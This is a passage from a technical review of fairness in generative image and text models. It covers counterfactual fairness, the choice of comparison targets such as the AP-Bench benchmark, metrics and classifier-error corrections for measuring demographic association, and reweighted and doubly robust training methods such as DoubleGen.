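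Rosenblatt and Witter say that they choose their own causal model, and their construction works given that freedom. But the same freedom makes counterfactual fairness an empty criterion, since any predictor that satisfies parity would count as counterfactually fair under a sufficiently convenient model. If the model has to describe how people's features actually arise, Silva is right that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness does not always imply parity either, because a counterfactually fair predictor can violate parity by using a feature that is correlated with the sensitive attribute but not influenced by it.

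Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, take a position between the two. They prove that counterfactual fairness can coincide with a group criterion, and that the way bias entered the data determines which one:

- With *measurement error*, it coincides with demographic parity. Their example is a prediction of reoffending where race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether the person commits it.
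- With *selection on the label*, it coincides with equalised odds. Illness and social class might both affect whether a patient has laboratory tests and so appears in the data.
- With *selection on the predictors*, it coincides with calibration, which requires that a given prediction be equally reliable in every group. A bank's records might cover only people whose finances and group membership led them to that bank.

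The test used census income data with a simulated sensitive attribute, and each bias was introduced deliberately. The table gives the difference between the groups on each criterion for a counterfactually fair predictor, where zero means the criterion holds.

| Bias in the data | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| Selection on the label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
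| Selection on the predictors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The theorem assumes that the sensitive attribute and the label have no causal link and that no causal effects cancel each other out. The second assumption is hard to meet for a program trained to satisfy parity, because training can achieve parity by making effects cancel. Silva describes a linear predictor that does this.

In a generator, the independence that Rosenblatt and Witter have to assume holds by construction, because the program draws its noise without regard to the request. So if changing the request never alters hair colour for a given draw of noise, the distribution of hair colour must be the same for both requests. The quantity corresponding to ρ is also observable, since anyone with access to the model can run both requests on the same noise. Independence between hair colour and the request still does not imply unit-level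 consistency, as the two sets of 250 blond draws show. Equalised odds and calibration do not help either, because they need a true label.

### Can race or sex be a cause?

A deeper objection is to the idea of changing a person's race or sex and nothing else. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), the counterfactual view of causation requires considering how an individual would have fared had "their race and only their race" been different. Anthis and Veitch illustrate the difficulty with Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant whom a program rates as high-risk. A White Bob might be someone born to White parents, or someone whose parents were born to White parents. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in another one. Each version has a different record, and the definition of counterfactual fairness does not specify which version to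 use.

Some critics think that none of these versions would help. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the problem is the assumption that race is a treatment one could apply to otherwise identical people, and that the debate has wrongly centred on the practical limits of manipulating race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, compare sex to religious status, which consists of beliefs, practices and doctrines rather than causing them from outside. They object that a diagram with an arrow from "sex" to "choice of department" wrongly presupposes that sex would keep its present meaning if all such patterns disappeared.

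Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by examining theories of race. Sceptics deny that races exist, so a counterfactual has nothing to change. Constructivists regard race as a product of history and power, so one cannot change a single person's race while holding the rest of society fixed. The counterfactual method best fits the view that race is a set of biological traits, which Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated.

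Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In their view, "changing race" is shorthand for a combination of more specific changes, each of which may be feasible even if the whole combination is not. Experimenters already vary one component when they put different names on otherwise identical job applications. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people disagree about what it means to perceive someone's race. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends such experiments by arguing that they manipulate a signal of race rather than race itself, which is compatible with constructivism. Whether a name counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral question. *What is perceived when race is perceived* also accepts empirical tests of discrimination, provided that researchers state and defend a theory of what race is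 and what treatment is fair.

The objection affects the three criteria for generators unequally. Independence and target matching require an intervention on a label or a prompt, which anyone can make by typing something different. But they also require someone to classify the people in the outputs, and a face classifier responds to signals of sex or race in Weinberger's sense. The objection applies fully to unit-level consistency, because saying that a portrait has changed in sex "and nothing else" requires deciding whether make-up, hair length and clothing are part of being a woman, result from it or merely accompany it.

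### The missing target

Zheng and colleagues prompted six language models 30 times each to create a chief executive in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. How far off this is depends on the figure used for comparison. Women make up 33.0% of current US chief executives and 49.8% of the resident population, and an equal split between women and men would be 50.0%. One could also hold that no particular share is required.

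The prompt, the outputs and the statistics don't determine which of these figures to use. Zheng and colleagues call this the *missing-target problem*. They call any distribution used for comparison a comparator, and they call it a target only if someone has justified it as the standard for a particular use. Justifying a target takes four commitments.

The evaluator states what the shares are shares of and what purpose they serve. Zheng and colleagues evaluate repeated portrayals of invented present-day people. A simulation of the workforce or a historical reconstruction would be a different use.

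The evaluator names the population whose representation counts and defends its relevance. For their use, Zheng and colleagues accept the residents of the country named in the prompt, on the premise that it matters whether members of that public appear. They do not accept current holders of the job. Schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination all shape the workforce, and which of these influences an invented character should reflect cannot be inferred from its statistics. If the declared purpose is to simulate the workforce, its composition may be the right target.

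Zheng and colleagues give every resident equal weight, so each group's share of the characters matches its share of the population. If every category gets equal weight instead, the shares depend on how the categories are drawn. If the categories are Christians, Muslims and people of no religion, Christians receive a third of the characters. Splitting Christians into Catholics and Protestants raises their combined share to a half, although the population has not changed.

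To obtain the numbers, the evaluator chooses a statistical source and a rule for matching words in the generated text to the source's categories. A census of residents serves as a proxy for the public, though residents may differ from citizens or the intended audience.

These commitments make the target the same for every occupation. They amount to an argument for both independence between occupation and demographic attributes and a particular set of shares. Most corrections of image generators take the population shares from the training data without a similar argument for that target. CelebA, for example, consists of celebrity photographs, and it is not obvious why generated faces should match its shares.

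### AP-Bench

Zheng and colleagues applied their target in a benchmark, AP-Bench. Each of the six models completed 8,640 tasks in English, for a total of 51,840 outputs. The tasks combined 12 countries or regions, six roles, two text formats and two kinds of prompt, with 30 repetitions of each combination. One kind of prompt did not mention demographic attributes. The other required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without suggesting any values.

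A separate program extracted these attributes from the text. It could use only explicit statements, so a name or an occupation did not count as evidence. Its average precision against human labels was 0.905, and its average recall was 0.945. Suitable population statistics existed for religion in 11 of the 12 places, for sexual orientation in six and for race or ethnicity in five. Gender was analyzed separately because the official sources record sex rather than gender.

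The scores below are Jensen–Shannon divergences in bits, averaged over three attributes (race or ethnicity, religion, and sexual orientation) for the prompts that required them. A score of one means the outputs share no category with the comparator.

| Model | Distance from population shares | Distance from equal categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.508 | 0.462 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.554 | 0.486 |
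| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.556 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.606 | 0.536 |

These distances are large. A model that gave every character the same religion would score about 0.24 on religion if 60% of residents held that religion, and about 0.55 if a quarter did. Chance cannot explain the results, since a model that matched the population exactly would almost never score above 0.033 with samples of this size.

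Changing the comparator from population shares to equal categories hardly affects the ranking, in which only the last two models swap places. It has a much larger effect on the score for a single combination of place, role, format and attribute, which moved by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. Some scores rose and others fell, so most of the movement cancels out in the overall averages.

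AP-Bench only partly reflects ordinary use, since few people ask a model to state a character's sexual orientation. Zheng and colleagues found that prompts that ask for such attributes and prompts that don't can produce different compositions. When the prompts didn't mention the attributes, only gender appeared often enough to compare all six models, with distances from 0.116 to 0.291. The benchmark also treats each attribute separately, so a model could match every target and still make all of its Muslim characters men.

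### The prompts also affect the verdict

Even with a justified target, the comparison depends on how the evaluator words the prompt, because wording affects the composition of the outputs. Vladimirova and colleagues cite a finding that changing "a person" to "one person" altered the demographic mix of images from SDXL and DALL·E 3. They also audited the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using prompts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. Averaged over the prompts, the gaps between the four groups were at most about six percentage points.

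The type of text made a greater difference. Stereotyped keywords appeared in more than 5% of outputs for every group when the model continued a story, but in less than 5% for every group when it wrote a personnel memo. An auditor who used only one of these formats could therefore flag all four groups or none, depending on the format. These figures show that an audit depends on its prompts. They are weaker evidence that conclusions about inequality would reverse, because they measure how common stereotypes are rather than whether the groups are treated differently.

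Vladimirova and colleagues propose that developers publish a *Fairness Card* with each evaluation, listing the prompts, sampling settings, scoring methods and treatment of refusals. Many audits discard refusals, but if a model declines requests about one group more often than requests about another, the remaining outputs can look balanced while users have unequal access. AP-Bench has a related gap because its main score excludes characters whose attributes the text does not state. Zheng and colleagues therefore report the share of usable outputs separately.

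### What follows from rejecting a premise

Zheng and colleagues present their target as one that others may contest, and the consequences depend on which premise a critic rejects.

Someone who denies that a country's residents are the relevant public has to defend another population, such as its citizens, the speakers of a language, the intended audience or the users of the system. Anyone who accepts the residents but rejects equal weight per person has to defend another weighting rule. Without a defensible population and rule, there is no target, and the distances in the table only describe the models. A critic who rejects the workforce as a standard could still argue for different targets for different occupations, with extra weight for groups that a particular profession has excluded.

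An objection to the census figures has a narrower effect. It changes the numbers and leaves the reasons for using the resident population intact.

Someone can accept the whole construction and still deny that distance from the target measures unfairness, a step that Zheng and colleagues treat as a separate premise. A critic might care only that every group appears at least occasionally, or that a model doesn't keep generating the same character. The models could rank differently under either standard.

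Several targets may also remain defensible after criticism, in which case Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting the range of results across them. For the generated chief executives, the range is informative because even the lowest share of women, 77%, exceeds the workforce share by 44 percentage points and the other two comparators by about 27. A model that made 40% of its chief executives women would overrepresent them relative to the current workforce but underrepresent them relative to the population.

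## Measuring the association that remains

To measure how much of the association remains in a corrected generator, an evaluator fixes a set of requests, draws many outputs for each, and labels the correlated attribute X in every output with a classifier or human annotators. The evaluator then compares the shares of each label across requests and with the target.

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, followed this procedure with eight image models. They used one neutral prompt for a portrait and six that added an emotion, and collected 1,000 faces from each model for each prompt. A program called FairFace labelled sex, race and age. When the detector found no face in an image, they generated a replacement. Prompts for fearful people lost the most images, because several models showed people covering their faces with their hands. If one sex is shown this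 way more often, the measured shares of men and women will be wrong.

### Expressing the gap as a number

For two requests and an attribute with two values, the difference in shares is enough. Total variation extends it to any number of values. If P and Q are the distributions of X for two requests, or for one request and the target, then

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average M = ½(P + Q):

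JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with logarithms to base 2 so that the result is in bits. Mutual information covers all requests at once and measures how much the request reveals about X:

I(A; X) = Σₐ P(a) · KL(P(X | a) ‖ P(X))

P(a) is the frequency of each request and P(X) the distribution of X over all outputs. For the invented collection of 1,000 photographs, with a target of 50% women, the measures are as follows:

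| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Women for "blond" and "not blond" | 80% and 40% | 50% and 50% |
| Difference in shares | 40 points | 0 |
| Total variation between the requests | 0.40 | 0 |
| Total variation from the target, "blond" | 0.30 | 0 |
| Total variation from the target, "not blond" | 0.10 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between the requests | 0.125 bits | 0 |
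| Mutual information | 0.091 bits | 0 |

The mutual information is calculated with a quarter of the requests being for blond people, as in the collection. If both requests were equally frequent, it would equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Because the value depends on the mix of requests, evaluators need to state that mix. A moderate gap can also look negligible in bits. Shares of 55% and 45% give only 0.007 bits, while a gap four times as wide gives 17 times as much.

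### A classifier that mislabels people

Suppose that a classifier is right on 95% of women and 90% of men, and that a generator draws both equally often. The classifier counts 95% of the women and also the 10% of men it mistakes for women, so it reports 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 52.5% women. For any true share p,

reported share = 0.95 · p + 0.10 · (1 − p)

Solving for p undoes the error:

p = (reported share − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10)

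This turns 52.5% back into 50%. The denominator, 0.85, is the sum of the two accuracies minus one, a quantity known as Youden's J.

For the uncorrected generator, the same classifier gives 78% and 44% women instead of 80% and 40%. The constant 0.10 cancels in the difference, so the measured gap is 40 times J, or 34 points instead of 40. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on generative drug discovery, derives this result and warns that the shrinkage can make a test against a tolerance too lenient. With a limit of 5 points, a true gap of 5.8 would be measured as 4.9 and pass. The constant does not cancel when a share is compared with a fixed target. A developer who adjusts the generator until this classifier gives 50% women ends up with 47%.

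*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) introduced this correction for image generators under the name CLEAM. Crowdworkers labelled about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs to closely approximate the true shares. By these labels, 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces were women. A classifier that was right on 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men gave an estimate of 61.0%, which the correction raised to 63.8%. A weaker classifier, with accuracies of 80.1% and 91.9%, gave 53.2%, which made the generator look almost balanced. The correction raised this estimate to 63.6%.

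Teo and colleagues found a relative error of at least 4.98% when they measured the GANs with uncorrected labels. They point out that some earlier papers had claimed fairness improvements smaller than this, of 0.32% to 2.35%. The comparison is loose, since a constant part of the error cancels when the same classifier measures two generators. But those papers scored distance from an even split, where that part remains.

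*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating prevalence from imperfect tests. The paper applies it to language models that grade text. Its confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the grader's accuracy, whereas CLEAM treats that accuracy as known. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, uses the same correction for labels on generated text.

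### Errors that change with the request

The correction assumes that the classifier's accuracy does not depend on the request. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 95% of blond women, 85% of dark-haired women, and 90% of men with either hair color. If the generator is perfectly balanced, the classifier would then label 52.5% of blond people and 47.5% of dark-haired people as women, a gap of 5 points when the true gap is zero.

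Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, found errors of this kind in three sex classifiers. They tested the classifiers on 26,400 faces generated by two versions of Stable Diffusion from prompts that named a sex, a race and usually a trait. The classifiers mislabelled women more often than men, particularly women generated with negative traits. In a similar check on their own models, Wei and colleagues found that FairFace classified at least 97% of each sex correctly under every emotion. The error therefore has to be measured on the images being studied.

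Both teams used the sex in the prompt as the true label, as did *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which tested classifiers on 1,832 faces from prompts such as "a group of three Black women". This avoids hand-labelling, but the labels are wrong when the image doesn't match the prompt. In *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) found that the HiDream image model matched the requested sex, age and race in 97.4% of portraits, but in only 21.9% of photographs of three people with different attributes.

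Correcting with the wrong accuracies can be worse than not correcting at all. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared pairs of language models using one set of grader accuracies for both, which produced a bias proportional to 1/J. In one test on biology questions, the corrected comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. A sex classifier with a J of 0.85 inflates such errors only slightly, but hand-labelling a sample of outputs from every request is still safest.

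With more than two categories, a *confusion matrix* replaces the two accuracies. It lists how often each true category receives each label, and the correction requires solving a system of linear equations. If the classifier can hardly distinguish two categories, small errors in the reported shares become large errors in the corrected shares. Wei and colleagues merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into one category because FairFace classified the Indian and Latino faces much less reliably than others. The 19 human raters also frequently confused faces from the merged groups.

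Attributes that come in degrees cause another difficulty. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained models on CelebA without labels or guidance and compared attribute frequencies in the outputs with those in held-out photographs. The average difference was as low as 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes, but never below 3.25 for attributes that come in degrees. Many images lie near the classifier's decision boundary for these attributes, so a slight change in appearance can flip many labels.

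### How many outputs are enough

With 1,000 outputs and a true share of 50%, the standard error of the measured share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 3.1 points either way. The difference between the measured shares for two such requests has a standard error of 2.2 points.

Correcting for label error also divides the noise by J, which raises it from 1.6 points to 1.9. If the classifier's accuracies are estimated from 200 hand-labelled women and 200 hand-labelled men, the noise rises to 2.4 points by the formula of Lee and colleagues. Generating more images can reduce this to 1.5 points at best, and only more hand-labelling can reduce it further.

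Estimating a rare group's share requires an interval that still works when the count is close to zero. Roos and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is based on exact binomial probabilities. It shows that a group that never appears in 1,000 outputs could still have a true share as high as 0.37%. Total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot be negative, so sampling noise pushes their estimates upwards. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, a generator that draws women and men equally often will, on average, appear to be 0.013 away from its target in total variation.

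### What equal shares can hide

Jiang and colleagues asked three models for portraits of people with 16 combinations of sex, age and race, then compared the portraits in pairs with a face-recognition program. Among pairs with the same combination, the program judged 94.7% of HiDream's and 83.0% of Qwen's to show the same person, compared with 3.7% of Flux's. Face recognition may be less reliable on generated faces, but the program used the same threshold for all three models. A set of HiDream portraits could match the target demographic proportions exactly and still show roughly one face per combination.

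A model can also portray a group in a stereotyped way. Doh and colleagues measured distances between faces in the feature space of CLIP, a network that converts images into lists of numbers. When the prompt to Stable Diffusion 3.5 named no trait, women's faces were closer to those generated as "attractive" than to those generated as "unattractive", while men's faces were closer to the "unattractive" ones. Making half of the outputs women would not change this. And if all the men wore glasses, a count of women and men would not reveal it unless someone labeled glasses too.

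### Quality within each group

To find out whether a generator draws some groups less well than others, evaluators compare its pictures of each group with real ones. The most common score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network converts every picture into a list of features, and the FID compares their means μ and covariance matrices Σ in the real (r) and generated (g) pictures:

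FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + trace(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

A lower FID is better. A single FID for all blond people would penalise the correction itself, because women make up 50% of the corrected generator's blond images but 80% of the real ones. Comparing generated blond men only with real blond men avoids this. However, small samples inflate the FID, and the invented collection's 50 blond men are far too few. The FID also combines poor realism and lack of variety into one number.

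*Precision* and *recall* measure the two separately. Precision is the fraction of generated pictures that lie close to real ones in feature space, and recall is the fraction of real pictures that lie close to generated ones. A single flawless portrait of a blond man, repeated 1,000 times, has perfect precision and almost no recall. Recall ignores proportions, so a generator that puts 95% of men in suits can still have high recall if the other 5% are varied enough. All three scores use real photographs as the standard, so copying the stereotypes in those photographs doesn't lower a generator's scores.

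The conformity score of Gaudi and colleagues is the share of outputs with the requested attributes. It also works for exclusions, such as a 4 that is neither green nor pink. It does not measure realism or attributes the request leaves open, and an average can hide which requests fail. For example, joint sampling with partial support scored 33%, which could mean that the 19 combinations in the training data always came out correctly and the other 81 did so only about 17% of the time.

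A model can score well on quality and still generate attributes in the wrong proportions. Zhang and colleagues found that BigGAN matched their large diffusion model on one overall quality score, but its attribute frequencies had shifted further from those in the data.

### Combinations and conditional tests

A generator that produces 500 Black men and 500 white women but never a Black woman would pass separate tests of sex and race, like the separate scores in AP-Bench. Real models come close to this. In the audit by Wei and colleagues, young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, a quarter of what an unbiased generator would produce.

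Testing combinations of attributes requires many more outputs than testing each attribute separately. Ten attributes with two values each have 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 contains about one output per combination on average. Evaluators therefore have to choose which combinations matter before they draw the sample.

Some tests also have to hold another attribute constant. An evaluator may accept that requests for grey hair return older people, and test only whether sex depends on hair colour among people of the same age, which is a test of *conditional independence*. Because age is continuous, hardly any two people match exactly, so the evaluator has to group them into age bands. Suppose that the share of women falls steadily from 60% at age 40 to 40% at age 60, whatever the hair colour. If the blond people in this band are 45 on average and the grey-haired people 55, women make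 up 55% of the blond people and 45% of the grey-haired people. The evaluator would measure a gap of 10 points even though there is none at any exact age.

Narrower bands reduce this error but leave fewer people in each. No test can avoid this problem without further assumptions, such as that shares change smoothly with age. If a test keeps false alarms to 5% for every conditionally independent distribution of continuous variables, it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time. For a whole image, evaluators can train a network to guess the request from the parts that should not depend on it. Success proves that those parts do depend on the request, but the network may also fail because it is too weak to detect the dependence.

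### The same seed with a different request

The random seed determines the noise from which a generator starts. In a seed-paired test, the evaluator runs two requests on the same seeds and compares the pictures pair by pair. On 1,000 seeds, the uncorrected generator produces 400 pictures of women for "not blond" and 800 for "blond". These totals could arise if 400 pairs changed from a man to a woman and none changed the other way, or if 600 changed from a man to a woman and 200 from a woman to a man. The association is the same in both cases, so it is measured by the net change rather than the number of changed pairs. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 percentage points. Pairing lowers it to 1.5 in the first case and raises it to 2.5 in the second.

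Paired tests can mislead when rewording a prompt changes the images without changing the prompt's meaning. Teo and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew 22.6% women for "A photo with the face of one person" and 54.8% for the same prompt with "a person". If both prompts were run on the same seeds, at least 32 of every 100 pictures would change from a man to a woman. In some of the pairs they print, the sex changes but the pose stays the same. An evaluator who saw such changes after adding "blond" to a prompt might wrongly attribute them to hair colour. A control that uses rewordings with the same meaning shows how many changes to expect from wording alone.

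The two pictures a seed produces depend on how the network happened to learn, so another network with identical shares could pair pictures differently. A few striking pairs are weak evidence, because anyone can search for seeds that produce them.

When a language model generates two texts from the same random numbers, those numbers stop being comparable once the texts diverge. This also limits name-swap tests of chatbots. Results can vary considerably between seeds even with the same prompts. When Vladimirova and colleagues reran their audit of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five seeds, the highest rate of stereotyped keywords in any of the four groups ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. An evaluator therefore has to average over many seeds before attributing a difference between two texts to the person's identity.

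## Reweighted and doubly robust training

Ordinary training copies the proportions in the data because every photograph counts equally in the loss. Developers can correct this during training by changing how much each photograph counts, by adding generated pictures to make up for missing ones, or by combining the two.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Inverse propensity weighting divides each training example's loss by its propensity. In the invented collection, this gives blond women's photographs a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5 and blond men's a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant does not move the minimum of the loss. Multiplying them by 0.25, the share of blond people, gives the 0.625 and 2.5 from the comparison of the two mixture formulas, so each sex counts as 125 photographs. If training only has to settle the probability q of drawing a woman, the average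 loss becomes

−0.5 · log q − 0.5 · log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.5.

The same reasoning applies to any loss ℓ that training averages over examples. Among people with X=x, only the share P(A=a | X=x) have the chosen value. Dividing their losses by this share makes them stand in for everyone with X=x, so that

E[ 1(A=a) / P(A=a | X) · ℓ(Y) ] = E[ ℓ(Y(a)) ]

where 1(A=a) equals 1 for examples with the chosen value and 0 for all others. The left side contains only observable quantities, and the right side is the loss on the counterfactual distribution. A developer who wants shares other than those of the population can instead weight each group by its target share divided by its share among blond people.

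Unequal weights make the result noisier. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures this loss of precision. For the 250 blond photographs it is 250²/390.6 = 160, so they determine an average about as precisely as 160 equally weighted photographs. The loss is much greater when a combination is rare. The table keeps the 200 blond women and reduces the number of blond men.

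| Blond men among the 500 men | Weight of each blond man | Weight of each blond woman | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 160 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 0.51 | 20 |
| 1 | 100.5 | 0.50 | 4 |

In the last row, half of the loss comes from a single photograph, and a large network can reduce the loss by memorising that man's face. In CelebA, where men make up 42% of all faces but 5.72% of blond faces, the weights would be about 7.3 for blond men and 0.62 for blond women. The effective sample size would be 29% of the number of blond faces.

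If X is a single attribute, developers can find the propensities by counting. With 31 yes-or-no attributes there are more than two billion combinations, so they have to estimate the propensities with a classifier, whose errors affect the generator's outputs. If it estimated 0.2 for men instead of 0.1, the blond men would count as 62.5 photographs and the women as 125, and the generator would produce 67% women. Capping large weights reduces the noise but also shifts the shares; in the invented collection, a cap of 1.9 would result in 57% women.

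### Plug-in generation

The *plug-in* method doesn't need propensities. Developers train an outcome model of P(Y | A=a, X=x), which can generate blond women and blond men on separate requests. They then sample x from the population shares and use the model to generate a matching picture. In the invented collection, half the requests are for a blond woman and half for a blond man. Developers can use these pictures directly or train a second generator on them.

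No weight can become extremely large here, but the outcome model still has to learn what blond men look like from 50 photographs. If it returned a woman for one in five requests for a blond man, the final share of women would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%. Dance and colleagues warn that such errors can be large when X includes many attributes.

*GDR-learners* (Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2025) points out that each method depends on one estimated model, whose error carries over to the training loss at the same order of magnitude. Combining the two methods can reduce this effect.

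### DoubleGen's corrected loss

DoubleGen, the method of Luedtke and Fukumizu, uses both a propensity model and an outcome model. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half, fit two auxiliary models. One estimates the inverse propensity 1/P(A=a | X=x), and the other draws an output ŷ from P(Y | A=a, X=x).
3. Train the generator on all the data with a corrected loss, using for each example the auxiliary models fitted on the other half.
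4. Discard the auxiliary models and sample from the generator in the usual way.

For an example with attributes x and output y, the corrected loss is

ℓ(ŷ) + 1(A=a) / π̂(x) · [ℓ(y) − ℓ(ŷ)]

where π̂(x) is the estimated propensity. A photograph of a dark-haired man contributes only ℓ(ŷ), the loss on a generated blond man. A photograph of a blond man, with π̂ = 0.1, contributes ten times the loss on the real photograph minus nine times the loss on a generated one. The 500 men in the collection contribute the following totals:

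| | Real blond men | Generated blond men |
|---|---|---|
| 450 men who are not blond | 0 | 450 |
| 50 blond men | 500 | −450 |
| Total | 500 | 0 |

If the propensities are correct, the generated pictures' contributions to the loss cancel on average, even if the outcome model is wrong. The loss then matches that of inverse propensity weighting. If instead the outcome model is correct, real and generated blond men have the same average loss, so the term in square brackets averages zero whatever the weight in front of it.

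Now suppose both models in the calculation are wrong. The propensity model estimates 0.2 for men, and the outcome model returns a woman for one in five requests for a blond man. The men's total is then 250 real photographs and 250 generated ones, of which 50 show women. The generator learns to draw 55% women, compared with 60% for the plug-in method and 67% for weighting. In general, a fraction 1 − π/π̂ of the outcome model's error remains, where π is the true propensity and π̂ is the estimate; in this example, the fraction is one half.

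But this fraction can exceed one in absolute value. If the propensity model estimated 0.025 instead of 0.1, the fraction would be −3 and only 20% of the generator's samples would be women, which is further from the target than the plug-in method's 60%. A doubly robust method can therefore do worse than the plug-in method when both models are wrong, even though it protects against an error in either one alone.

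The split into halves, called *cross-fitting*, prevents the outcome model from being tested on its own training data. If the model had been trained on a blond man's photograph, it could reproduce it exactly. The difference ℓ(y) − ℓ(ŷ) would then be zero even if the model were wrong about everyone else, and the correction would fail.

Because only the loss changes, the same procedure works for diffusion models, flow matching and autoregressive text models. Melnychuk and Feuerriegel extend the correction to GANs and to generators that take some of the attributes in X as input. Dance and colleagues apply a related correction to flows that start from observed samples instead of noise, and *Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching* (Guan, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) does the same. All these methods assume that X includes every confounder, and neither auxiliary model can correct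 for an unrecorded one.

### The error bound

Luedtke and Fukumizu prove a bound on how far the trained generator's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss on the counterfactual distribution. Up to constant factors, and with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˢ, the excess is at most

approximation error + complexity + s/n + (error of the inverse propensity)² · (error of the outcome model)²

The approximation error is the error of the best network of the chosen kind. The complexity term grows with the variety of functions the network can represent and shrinks as the number of examples n increases. These two terms and s/n would appear even if developers could train directly on photographs of the counterfactual population. Only the last term comes from the auxiliary models, and it is zero if either model is exact.

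Because the errors of the two auxiliary models are multiplied, moderate errors in both are also tolerable. With 160,000 examples and an error of 0.05 in each model, the last term is 0.05⁴, or 1/160,000. The complexity term is at least 1/n, so the auxiliary models' errors would not dominate the bound. For diffusion models, Luedtke and Fukumizu show that the generator's total variation distance from the target shrinks at nearly the rate known for ordinary diffusion models, if the auxiliary models are accurate enough and the target distribution is smooth enough.

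The bound describes how the error shrinks with more data, but a developer can't use it to work out how many photographs are enough, because one of its constants is at least 1,350 and, for text models, another grows exponentially with the length of the text. The proof also requires the inverse propensities to stay below a fixed limit. Rare combinations therefore remain a problem for DoubleGen, which still multiplies their losses by large weights.

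### Smiling faces

Luedtke and Fukumizu trained diffusion models to generate CelebA faces as if everyone smiled. They used 162,770 photographs for training, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and set aside 39,829 for evaluation. They included 31 attributes in X and left out another eight, such as high cheekbones and an open mouth, because smiling could plausibly cause them.

A set of decision trees estimated the inverse propensity. The outcome model found the 200 smiling people whose attributes were most similar and returned one of their photographs at random. Its outputs were therefore real faces, and the only possible errors were in the choice of person. To test robustness, Luedtke and Fukumizu also fitted a deliberately wrong version of each model. The wrong outcome model used only dark-haired people, and the wrong propensity model divided the weights of lighter-haired people by four.

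The table compares the results with those of an uncorrected model trained only on smiling faces. One column gives the Fréchet distance using features from a face-recognition network, and another gives it using features from a general image network. The kernel distance is another way to compare the face features, which precision and recall also use. All three distances are relative to the uncorrected model, and lower is better.

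| Auxiliary models | Method | Fréchet, face features | Kernel, face features | Precision | Recall | Fréchet, general features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uncorrected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Both right | Plug-in | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Both right | Weighting | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Both right | DoubleGen | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
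| Outcome wrong | Plug-in | 1.90 | 2.17 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.76 |
| Outcome wrong | DoubleGen | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Propensity wrong | Weighting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Propensity wrong | DoubleGen | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Both wrong | DoubleGen | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 1.28 |

With good auxiliary models, all three corrections reduce the distances by similar amounts. They also raise recall and slightly lower precision, so the generated pictures cover more of the variety in real faces but resemble real faces slightly less often. When the outcome model is wrong, the plug-in method produces too many dark-haired people and its recall falls to 0.34, while DoubleGen's scores barely change.

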